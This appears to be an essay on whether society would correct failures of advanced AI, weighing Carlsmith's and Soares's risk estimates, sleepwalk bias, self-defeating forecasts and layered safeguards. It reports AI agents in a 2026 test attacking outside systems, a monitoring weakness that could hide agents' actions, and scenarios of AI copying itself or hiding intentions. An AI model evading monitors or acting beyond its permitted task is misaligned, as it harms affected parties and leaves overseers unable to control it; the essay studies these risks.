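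Leaving these decisions to companies has some advantages, since they have the technical information and can stop a test without waiting for a court or legislature. But the same company bears the cost of a pause and decides when to end it. In October, METR and Redwood said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Until someone outside the company does, the public has to rely on OpenAI's word for part of the correction.

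One company's response also has a wider limit. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response will probably have to address at least one of the basic causes of the problem: the difficulty of making these systems safe, the strong incentives to use them anyway, or the number of people and organisations able to take the risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's research may help with the first. Their pauses don't remove the incentives or bind anyone else.

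Anthropic similarly distinguishes between slowing down within one company and slowing down across the field. It says a field-wide slowdown needs coordination between governments and industry, and a way for others to verify compliance. That becomes harder as more organisations can build advanced systems. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. An agreement between today's few frontier companies might gain valuable time, but it wouldn't cover everyone who could build similar systems a few years later.

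### Climate change and nuclear power

In Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, scientists eventually identified the problem and governments heard about it, but the later steps of the response failed and the problem kept growing. He says this was partly because many countries and companies were involved, some of which denied or played down the evidence, and partly because those causing the harm had reasons to continue. More warnings wouldn't necessarily change those reasons.

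Nuclear power had almost the reverse problem. Accidents at nuclear plants are sudden and visible, and investigators can usually trace them to a particular reactor. But Carlsmith thinks the cuts in nuclear power that followed such accidents plausibly did more harm than good. A society that reacts strongly may still choose the wrong response, for example by banning useful AI systems while a more dangerous kind remains in use.

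Incidents aren't always necessary for restraint. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021, and more use of those weapons, than there has been. This suggests that governments sometimes limit a technology because they fear what it could do. It is a more hopeful precedent than climate change, although businesses had no everyday use for nuclear weapons, as they do for AI.

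The AI incidents of 2026 resemble nuclear accidents in that investigators could connect the damage to particular models and tests. The pressure to continue looks more like the pressure in climate policy, because many companies and countries expect to benefit from advanced AI, and any that slows down alone gives up some of that benefit. I therefore expect quick repairs after visible accidents and a much slower response to the incentives for taking risks, though we can't estimate from two historical examples how often either would happen.

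Neither example includes an opponent. Radioactive contamination can be hard to remove, but, as Carlsmith points out, it isn't trying to avoid removal, unlike the AI systems in his worst scenarios.

### Why small incidents are weak evidence about severe ones

In July, OpenAI controlled the computers its models were running on, had records of their messages and reasoning, and could stop the tests and restrict access to the models. The models were also trying to do well on a test rather than to survive a shutdown. OpenAI would have few of these advantages against a system that had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

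Society's success in correcting small incidents is weak evidence that it would correct severe ones. Suppose society is equally likely to be robust or fragile. A robust society corrects 95% of small incidents and 80% of severe ones, while a fragile society corrects 90% and 20%. Before seeing any incidents, we should put the chance of correcting a severe one at 50%.

Now suppose people correct ten small incidents in a row. The chance of this is 60% in a robust society and 35% in a fragile one, so it is modest evidence of robustness, and the chance of correcting a severe incident rises only from 50% to 58%. A single failure to correct a small incident would instead have lowered that chance from 50% to 40%. One failure is more informative than one success here because a robust society fails half as often as a fragile one, while the two succeed almost equally often.

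Whether we count the response to the July attack as a success therefore matters a lot. OpenAI did stop the agents, and its disclosure helped others. But on 27 June it had already traced suspicious activity to the test, early enough to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face. I count that as a failure of early correction followed by a successful late one. Someone who records only the final outcome will be too optimistic about how society would deal with a faster or better hidden failure.

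Mild problems may not reveal that more serious ones exist. In an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help it recognise a repeat, but the people who designed the earlier tests were also looking for dangerous behaviour.

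A severe incident could produce a much stronger response than any seen in 2026, such as the bans Carlsmith imagines. A two-week pause at one company is no evidence against this. Those who expect society to respond by default may be right that it would try much harder. But we can't tell from the small incidents whether society would still be able to find the systems and shut them down.

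## The case that the single number makes risk look too high

Anyone who estimates the probability of failed correction has to imagine how people would respond to AI systems that don't exist yet. It is easy to picture those systems in a world with today's laws, regulators and level of public concern. If society would have changed a great deal by then, the estimate may be too high. The argument for this has three premises:

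1. People who estimate the number tend to assume that society will respond to dangerous AI about as strongly as it does now.
2. Society will probably respond much more strongly once the danger is easier to see.
3. A much stronger response would make correction considerably more likely to succeed.

Conclusion: estimates of the probability of failed correction tend to be too high.

The size of the error depends on both the second and third premises. Let q be the chance of a much stronger response, f₀ the chance that correction fails without one, and f₁ the chance that it fails with one. The correct probability that correction fails is qf₁ + (1 − q)f₀. Someone who forgets about the stronger response will give f₀ instead, which is too high by q(f₀ − f₁).

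Suppose the chance of failure without a stronger response, f₀, is 60%, and a stronger response is 75% likely. If that response would cut the chance of failure to 20%, the overall chance is 30%, and an estimate that ignores the response is twice as high as it should be. If the response would cut it only to 50%, the overall chance is 52.5%, and ignoring the response makes little difference.

### Sleepwalk bias

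In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that people too often predict that society will sleepwalk into disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters, shortages of natural resources, and the Y2K problem, in which computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have become catastrophes if people hadn't worked hard to prevent them.

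One cause he suggests is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that people confuse warnings with forecasts. A warning describes what will happen if nobody takes appropriate action, while a forecast has to allow for whatever action people will take. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of failing if nobody repairs it, a 1% chance if somebody does, and a 90% chance of being repaired. A warning of 60% is correct, but the correct forecast is about 7%.

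People who want action have a reason to blur the difference between predicting disaster and warning of what would happen if society didn't respond. The prediction is more alarming, because everyone expects at least some response to a serious danger and can easily dismiss the warning. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this is why climate scientists often sound more pessimistic in popular media than in their papers. They may fear that a forecast that allowed for society's response would weaken that response.

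Schubert presents the bias as one reason to worry somewhat less, but says stronger reasons could outweigh it. Researchers who study existential risk may share the bias, but they have thought about these problems a lot and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He also warns that reducing efforts against existential risk because of the bias would be dangerous.

Commenters on his post gave examples of the opposite error, in which people might reasonably have expected somebody to act. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, although many of its generals had ruled out another war on two fronts. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but it had too few lifeboats and its crew didn't fill the ones it had. Others mentioned the 2008 financial crisis and climate change.

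Schubert replied that his claim was about averages. He accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but thinks they do it less often than others predict. He also asked whether the examples involved mistaken forecasts or only sleepwalking. If everyone in 1914 had expected the diplomats to fail, the war would not be evidence that people are too optimistic.

Even a long list of cases can't settle a claim about averages. One commenter pointed out that this would take a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to assemble. Averted disasters are also hard to tell from false alarms. The cartoonist Scott Adams, quoted by another commenter, says that humanity always avoids the slow-moving disasters it sees coming, and one of his examples is that oil hasn't run out. But if oil was never about to run out, the example is little evidence of how well people respond to danger. The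 list also can't include a case of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

More useful for AI is a set of conditions that Schubert added after reading the comments. He thinks sleepwalking is more likely if:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react;
- it is unclear whether it will happen, or it is hard to observe;
- more immediate concerns crowd it out, especially among voters;
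- conflicts get in the way, or each party would rather leave the cost of prevention to others;
- the problem is technically harder than people first thought.

All five could apply to AI. Schubert lists artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe, and Carlsmith worries about rapid progress, systems that hide their intentions and competition between developers. Schubert also suspects that people don't distinguish enough between situations that favour sleepwalking and those that don't. If he is right, they will overestimate the failure rate on paths where AI progress is slow and its dangers are visible, but may underestimate it where progress is fast and the dangers are hidden.

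### Will regulation come by default?

In November 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett applied this argument to AI. He thought many stories about AI risk assumed humanity would be inattentive. In one of them, by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and another AI tries to escape from its data centre, yet people forget these incidents as quickly as they would an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible because people already understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect many more. Harm from a new technology that becomes more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

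Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, the UK had organised an international summit, leading AI scientists had warned of extinction, and members of Congress were discussing legislation. This happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. Barnett expected regulation to become stricter and broader as AI became more capable. He thought progress would be gradual enough for people to see and study the risks of particular models, and that governments would often listen to experts.

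He also gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated environment, for example, or examine its internal workings for hidden motives. If transformative AI arrived before 2035, he put the probability at 75–94%.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order included provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, and it directed agencies to study the risks of AI. The Conference Board attributes the revocation to concerns that the order stifled innovation.

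This counts against the idea that regulation grows steadily with capability, since AI models improved a great deal during those 15 months. It also shows a weakness in Barnett's evidence, which was mostly statements, meetings and an order that the next president could cancel. But his forecast runs until 2035, and one reversal doesn't refute it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the White House issued a new executive order on AI innovation and security in June 2026, and that two members of Congress had by then drafted a bipartisan AI bill. Political attention had returned, though a draft bill imposes no requirements.

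Several people replied to Barnett that regulation might come but still fail to address the risk. One feared that a government would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for AI models that anyone can download. The same critic found the UK summit's declaration very vague and noted that it barely mentioned losing control of AI.

Barnett was also more worried about bad rules than about having none. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong bipartisan support. The act made it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted material, even for people who weren't infringing copyright, and some argue that it discouraged cryptography research.

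Even well-designed regulation could also be too weak. If alignment is extremely hard, no ordinary amount of regulation may be enough, even with excellent advice. Barnett saw no strong evidence that alignment is this hard. Another critic replied that there was no strong evidence against this either, and worried that the summit hadn't even considered a moratorium on advanced AI.

One of Barnett's critics bet that Barnett's forecast would come true, but thought that the problem of detecting and fixing deceptive AI would probably still be mostly unsolved in 2035. In the notation above, this critic agrees that q is high and thinks f₁ is close to f₀. Barnett's evidence is almost entirely about q, so even if he is right about regulation, the probability of failed correction may fall only slightly.

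The same critic objected that the response in 2023 was due in large part to people who were already worried about AI risk, so it was weak evidence of what would happen without them. Barnett replied that these people will almost certainly keep intervening, so a forecast should include what they do. That is reasonable, as long as the forecast doesn't lead them to stop.

### Forecasts that change the risk

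Suppose a forecaster publishes a risk of p, and people who read the forecast take precautions that reduce the actual risk to

r(p) = 0.5 − 0.8p

The formula works for forecasts up to 62.5%, at which point the risk reaches zero and stays there. Without any forecast, the risk is 50%. If the forecaster publishes this figure, people take precautions and the risk falls to 10%, so the forecast is far too high. If she publishes 10% instead, people do much less and the risk is 42%. The only forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it is the one for which p = r(p):

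p = 0.5 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 0.5, and p ≈ 0.28

In this example, the forecaster can't both be as accurate as possible and do the most good. Publishing 28% makes her forecast correct but leaves people with nearly three times the risk they would face if she published 50%. If she publishes 50% and no disaster happens, critics may accuse her of exaggerating, although the risk would have been 50% if she had published nothing.

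A comment on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains that at least one consistent forecast exists if the actual risk changes continuously with the published one. The actual risk can't be below a published risk of 0% or above a published risk of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%.

A consistent forecast can be impossible if the response to forecasts changes suddenly at a threshold. Suppose a government ignores any forecast below 30%, which leaves the risk at 50%, and acts on any forecast of 30% or more, which reduces the risk to 10%. Every forecast below 30% is then too low, and every forecast of 30% or more is too high. Real governments rarely respond this mechanically, and if the chance that the government acts rises smoothly with the forecast, a consistent forecast exists.

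Many forecasts have no effect on the outcome. Predicting when the sun will swallow the Earth doesn't change how fast the sun burns hydrogen. In other cases, the people involved already know that the forecast takes their actions into account. In the essay's example, a star footballer keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect his team to win.

The consistent forecast also depends on b, the strength of the forecast's effect on the risk. If the actual risk is 0.5 − bp, where p is the forecast, the consistent forecast is 0.5/(1 + b). This is 28% when b is 0.8 but 49% when b is 0.02, so with the smaller b the forecaster can almost ignore her own influence. One person's estimate of AI risk is probably closer to the second case. A joint warning from many leading scientists or a widespread belief that governments will deal with the problem could have a much larger effect.

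The essay recommends conditional forecasts. A forecaster could say that the risk is 50% if society does nothing and 10% if it responds strongly, and people's reactions to the forecast wouldn't make either figure wrong. Conditional forecasts would also reveal hidden disagreements. The essay suggests that estimates of AI risk differ so much partly because some people expect strict regulation or large investments in safety and others don't.

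### What Ord's one in ten already includes

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains one of the best-known estimates of AI risk, a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explains this as roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Society's response is not a separate premise in this calculation, but Ord says in the book that his estimates allow for people making substantial efforts to reduce the risks.

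Toby Ord's best guess for the total risk from all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war, is 1 in 6. He would put it at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He expects AI and biotechnology to produce near misses and other signs that are impossible to ignore, which would lead people to act. He prefers the lower figure as his main estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define over a century.

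Ord gives no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. If it were also double his main estimate, it would be 20%. A reader who compared his 10% with someone else's 20% for a world without further efforts might conclude that the two disagreed, even if they agreed about everything. Averaging the figures would give 15%, which would be too high as a forecast and too low as an estimate of the risk without further efforts. Someone who halved Ord's 10% because society was bound to respond would be counting the same response twice.

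Such a mistake would be hard to notice from the size of the numbers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA quotes Ord's caution that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, the range is about 3% to 30%, which includes both figures in the example. MichaelA also finds it unclear whether the estimate covers only AI systems that seize control, or also deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI. Two people could therefore agree about society's response and still be estimating different risks.

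Ord doesn't assume that visible danger will stop people. He told Wiblin and colleagues that some decision-makers saw the ability to assure mutual destruction as an advantage of nuclear weapons. He also worries about which developers will go ahead if the evidence for AI risk remains uncertain. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of disaster, but individual developers' estimates range from 2% to 50%. Those who believe 2% are the most likely to go ahead, so a response that persuades most developers may still fail.

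Covid-19 tested some of Ord's expectations soon after his book came out. He had written that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he says that it did at first, but that the response polarised along national and political lines within months. Spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in the UK and worse in the US. Yet several vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two. The pandemic therefore supports neither general optimism nor general pessimism about society's response.

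In the same talk, Ord said that governments had made great progress on AI, and he mentioned Biden's order as one of the improvements. But he also said the race between companies had become more dangerous, and he saw no clear direction for the overall risk.

### Which estimates have this problem?

The charge applies best when someone presents a warning as a forecast, or tells a story in which AI changes enormously but nobody changes their behaviour. Hobbhahn's scenario is an example. Barrett and Baum's fault tree would also overstate the risk if someone added probabilities to it without accounting for the laws and bans it leaves out of containment.

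The objection that the estimate leaves out society's response doesn't apply to Ord, who says he included one, and it applies poorly to Carlsmith, who discusses recalls, new laws, bans and better defences at length and expects people to adjust to the problems they see. His 40% may still be too high, but only if he underrates how much these responses would achieve, and showing that takes a different argument. Any discount for people acting once they see the danger also belongs partly in his fourth premise, since the fifth applies only after a trillion dollars of damage.

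Soares's implied probability of at least 95% doesn't prove sleepwalk bias either, because a person can expect a large response and still think it would fail. To show that such an estimate is too high, a critic would have to argue that the response would work, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that a response would occur. The company responses of 2026, for example, mostly repaired particular faults.

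For many other estimates, nobody can tell what response from society the forecaster assumed. The percentages in the *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* survey, for example, don't show what each person assumed about laws, regulators or public opinion. Some may have pictured today's institutions, and others a much more alarmed society. A better survey would ask each person for two numbers, one assuming society responds no more strongly than it does today and one assuming the response they actually expect. It would also ask anyone who gave the same number twice whether they expected no stronger response or thought it wouldn't help.

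## The case that the single number makes risk look too low

A forecaster can expect society to respond strongly to dangerous AI and still underestimate the risk. She may picture people stopping one dangerous system when they would have to stop many, or give the fifth premise a moderate probability without considering how bad things would already be by then. Some errors affect only the probability of failed correction, but others can occur whenever someone multiplies the probabilities of a list of premises.

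### Correction has to keep working

If people have a 95% chance each year of keeping dangerous AI under control, their chance of doing so for 20 years in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Likewise, if 20 companies each have an independent 95% chance of controlling their own systems, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks its premises make this easy to overlook. They describe a catastrophe that humanity has to avoid, so readers tend to ask whether a particular AI system or group of systems would take over. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where nobody is going to deploy such a system. He compares this to a strategy board game, where players aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly confident of winning. For example, the main developers might agree to slow down, use safe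 and limited AI to watch for dangerous systems, and do a great deal of safety research. If such positions are hard to reach, a very high probability of failure may be correct, even though many people would feel overconfident giving one.

Lifland gives the fifth premise 80% and all six premises together 30%. Changing only the fifth premise in Carlsmith's estimate to 80% would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to about 10%. The rest of the gap comes from Lifland's higher numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, so the two disagree about much more than correction.

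Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI or suffer some unrelated disaster. But he agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that would disempower it, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that other disasters were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they were good in other ways.

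A single number can allow for repeated attempts. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers everything up to 2070, so his 40% should already account for every attempt at correction in that period. A constant risk of about 2.5% a year compounds to 40% over 20 years. Anyone who finds 2.5% a year implausibly low has a reason to raise the 40%, but the need for repeated success isn't a reason by itself.

The 36% also depends on the yearly risk never changing. If people learn from each year's problems, the risk might fall:

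| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of no failure in 20 years | Chance of no failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year | 64% | 60% |
| Starts at 5% and falls by a fifth each year | 78% | 78% |

In the last row, nearly all the danger comes in the first 20 years. This gives one way to define Lifland's win condition precisely, as a state in which all the remaining yearly risks add up to very little. A low yearly risk isn't enough, because it compounds if it never falls.

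In his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the risk to fall. He thinks people will probably deploy systems in limited settings, find out what goes wrong, and withdraw some of them, so it is misleading to imagine them pressing a big red button once and hoping for the best. The chance of disaster at each stage should reflect what people have learned by then.

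There is also a reason to expect the risk to rise. In their published responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI becomes harder to remove as people use it more widely in the economy. People might therefore understand dangerous systems better every year and still find them harder to shut down.

A forecaster who is unsure how competent society is will underestimate its chance of long-run success if she compounds her average yearly success rate. Suppose society's yearly chance of success is the same every year and is equally likely to be 99% or 91%. The average is 95%, and 0.95^20 gives about a 36% chance of getting through 20 years. The actual chance is the average of 0.99^20 and 0.91^20, which is about 48%.

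### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the name "multiple stage fallacy" for making an event look unlikely by listing many stages it supposedly requires, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. The chain rule is correct, so any mistake must be in the stages or their probabilities. People may be reluctant to assign a stage 95% or 99%, or may not update their views enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened. They may also treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it.

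Soares argues that Carlsmith's report makes the risk look too low. If people give each stage a probability of about 50%, multiplying six stages gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 1/8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

Carlsmith's own numbers provide a partial test. If he gave every premise about 50% regardless of its content, going from six premises to three should have raised his total eightfold. It stayed at about 5%, because he gave the broader premises lower probabilities. This is only weak evidence in his favour, since he wrote both versions and could have made the second agree with the first. Soares's total did differ between versions. It was 77% for three premises and 69% for six, based on quick estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. He takes the difference as a sign that he isn't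 immune to the fallacy either, but eight points is small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%.

Forecasters are particularly at risk of rethinking too little when they reach the fifth premise, because four others have to come true before it applies. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a pessimistic view of AI, on which each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and an optimistic view, on which each has a 30% chance. The probability that all six are true is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is about 27%. If the forecaster instead gives each premise its average probability of 60% and multiplies, the result is 0.6^6, or about 5%. That is too low because once four premises have come true, the pessimistic view is almost certainly right, so the fifth should get 89% rather than 60%. The earlier example of worlds with moderately strong and very strong systems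 shows the same effect, but here it builds up over the whole chain.

Carlsmith accepts that something like this could happen. He suggests that a fast takeoff, a generally incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general might make several premises true together. He had also been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity may occur together more often than he had assumed. But he sees little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds to it. A forecaster who assumed that every premise had the same underlying cause would overestimate the total probability.

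Reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make an overall estimate too high. The philosopher David Thorstad, another reviewer, gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, for an overall estimate of 0.00002%. If he had raised both to 5% to avoid sounding overconfident, his overall estimate would have been 500 times higher. The fallacy lowers estimates mainly for people who think the premises are very likely.

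In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith considers catastrophes in which some of his premises are false. He says the last three premises would hold in almost any such catastrophe, so the false ones would mostly be the incentives or alignment premise. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He doubts that such cases make up more than about half of the risk. If they were half, his 5% risk estimate would become 10%, but his probability of failed correction would stay the same.

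He also warns that people who refuse to split a claim into premises can overlook how many things must be true for it to hold. Another participant in that discussion says that good forecasters often use chains of premises in geopolitics. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and thinking through each step usually corrects this. However, the longest chain this forecaster remembered using had four steps.

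### Is survival the conjunction?

Soares thinks Carlsmith has the structure of the argument backwards. Carlsmith lists conditions for catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. Soares would list conditions for survival. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who deal with alignment competently. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. (These aren't Soares's own estimates.)

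Any probability can be written as a product of the probabilities of several conditions. If catastrophe requires six conditions at 50% each, the risk is 1.6%, but if survival requires six such conditions, the risk is 98.4%. We can't tell which figure is right by counting the conditions, so we have to ask whether the outcome really requires all of them.

Carlsmith objects that survival in the example doesn't require all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%, which is about twice the original 22.5%.

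Carlsmith thinks some arguments really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks others only look conjunctive because someone has divided them badly. Soares's example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver's prediction that Donald Trump would probably not win the Republican nomination, which Silver based on a series of stages. Carlsmith says that if Trump's skill as a campaigner was what mattered at every stage, a good argument would have made that skill a premise.

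This dispute is about how to build any chain of premises, and it doesn't show that 40% is too low for the fifth premise. The length of the list doesn't settle it either. Carlsmith's later, shorter version of his report, prepared for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, argues from three main events and puts the chance of all three by 2070 above 10%. The shorter list can't explain the increase, because his three-premise version from 2021 gave about 5%.

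### A narrow band for warning shots

Soares has separate reasons to think that correction will fail. He expects very few AI systems to be strong enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. In his view, a small improvement in an AI's thinking can greatly increase what it can do. An AI that is 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines doesn't have 90% of the power that they would give it. AI developers might go within a weekend from systems that cause expensive failures to systems that can kill everyone. If so, humanity would usually have lost already by the time the damage reached a trillion dollars, and the fifth premise would deserve a probability close to his 95%.

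Carlsmith doubts that this holds for technology in general. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved gradually until they could cross the Atlantic. But he finds it plausible that successive generations of AI models could differ greatly in the quality of their thinking, in which case developers might cross the band quickly.

A narrow band wouldn't rule out smaller warnings. The AI incidents of 2026 cost far less than a trillion dollars, and developers still learned from them. Anyone who expects such warnings to prevent larger failures should lower the probability of the fourth premise, even if they agree with Soares about the fifth. One anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report did roughly this, assigning 10% to high-impact failures because of warning shots and feedback, but 90% to disempowerment. The reviewer's total was about 2%, so the total can be lower than Carlsmith's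 even when the probability of failed correction is very high.

Soares also expects society to waste any large warning it gets. He calls Covid-19 a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He thinks the benefits of this research are doubtful and only a few academics defend it. AI has obvious benefits and very rich companies behind it, so he expects governments to find AI much harder to restrain. He imagines a developer who finds an AI system planning to kill everyone and simply retrains it until such plans stop appearing.

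Carlsmith finds the Covid example fairly compelling, but he thinks such an obvious plan would cause much more alarm. He points to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters. Even irrational suspicion of new technology could help in this case. He can imagine research bans and governments threatening to bomb one another's computing centres if an AI killed 50 million people and humanity stopped it only by turning off the internet.

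Soares agrees that a disaster like that might change society's course, but he thinks it is too unlikely, because the AI would have to be strong enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone. For the largest warnings, their main disagreement is therefore about how wide that range of capability is. For smaller ones, they disagree about how competent institutions are. Both disagreements are about correction itself, and they would remain even if nobody multiplied the probabilities of the premises.

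### When one safeguard depends on another

The model of four survival stories treats a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight as layers of protection. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that these differ from the layers in a standard Swiss cheese model. Against Covid-19, for example, governments closed borders, households limited their movements, and individuals washed their hands. These layers were all in place at once, and people could wash their hands whether or not their government had closed the border. In the survival-stories model, each layer matters only after the earlier ones have failed, and those failures can weaken it.

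This doesn't change the formula for the probability of destruction, but it does affect the numbers. Someone who knows nothing about the layers might give each a 50% chance of working, which makes the probability of destruction 6.25%. Grossi then divides successful oversight into two equally likely kinds, one that relies on aligned AI and one that doesn't. If alignment has failed, the kind that relies on it can't work, so he lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%. The probability of destruction rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.)

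Banning powerful AI would also be a crude form of oversight, but a ban that has failed can't provide it. If the original 50% chance that oversight works is split equally among aligned AI, a ban and other means, only the share from other means remains. Oversight then has about a 17% chance of working, and the probability of destruction is 10.4%.

The direction of this adjustment is more convincing than its size. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would always provide oversight. But if alignment has a 50% chance of success, aligned AI accounts for the full 50% chance that oversight succeeds, which leaves no chance that oversight works without it. Oversight would then fail whenever alignment did, and the total would be 12.5%. Someone who gave oversight 50% after imagining a world without aligned AI has already made the adjustment and shouldn't make it again. Grossi acknowledges that the principle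 behind his starting point, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we can't tell apart, is controversial.

Any argument with several layers can have this problem, but it matters especially for correction. A forecaster who is counting on aligned AI systems to catch dangerous ones has to ask whether anyone would have aligned systems if alignment had proved very hard.

Grossi also describes two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out. One, state-space uncertainty, is not knowing all the possibilities. A forecaster could add a catch-all layer for unknown ways to survive, but has no good way to choose its probability. If the layer had a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, it would halve the 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it turned out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the total would fall to about 0.4%. Any list of premises can leave out possibilities,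 and here the omission makes the risk look too high.

Option uncertainty means not knowing what a choice will lead to. Grossi's main example is a failed attempt at correction. After a warning shot, governments might try to ban powerful AI and cut funding for research. If someone eventually built it anyway, people would have to oversee it with outdated methods. He suggests something similar happened with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents slowed work on safer reactors and left people using older ones.

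The chain rule can allow for this, because the probability that oversight fails is conditional on there being no ban. But that condition covers both cases where people tried to pass a ban and cases where no one tried. If these are equally likely, and oversight fails 80% of the time after a failed attempt and 60% of the time otherwise, the correct average is 70%. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a ban needs the two separate figures, since a failed campaign would make oversight more likely to fail.

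### Dangers that build up without a warning

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the model covers too few kinds of catastrophe. She would add a future in which AI systems take so many resources that people survive with extremely low wellbeing. She would also add what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks, in which many AI systems gradually weaken the institutions people depend on until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse. A technical plateau might not prevent this, because no single AI system would need to be extremely powerful.

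Vredenburgh compares AI risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. By the time a failure was large enough to alarm people, the whole system was fragile. If AI risk builds up in the same way, the first clear warning shot may come too late to correct the problem. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well institutions would withstand shocks, as central banks do with stress tests, instead of waiting for an accident.

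Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already covers slow dangers because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, since the systems would have been powerful enough to do it. This answers the complaint that the model leaves out slow dangers, but not the worry about correction, because people could still notice a slow danger too late. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their original definition left out very low wellbeing, but they question how likely this outcome is, because AI systems that wanted resources enough to reduce people to bare subsistence would probably take the rest too.

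Vredenburgh also doubts that caution alone would lead to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new AI system may add only a tiny risk, so someone who judges one system at a time might never see a reason to stop. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem. But they argue that, in theory, a careful decision-maker would also take into account that each year's development makes later development more likely and harder to reverse, and would eventually impose a ban.

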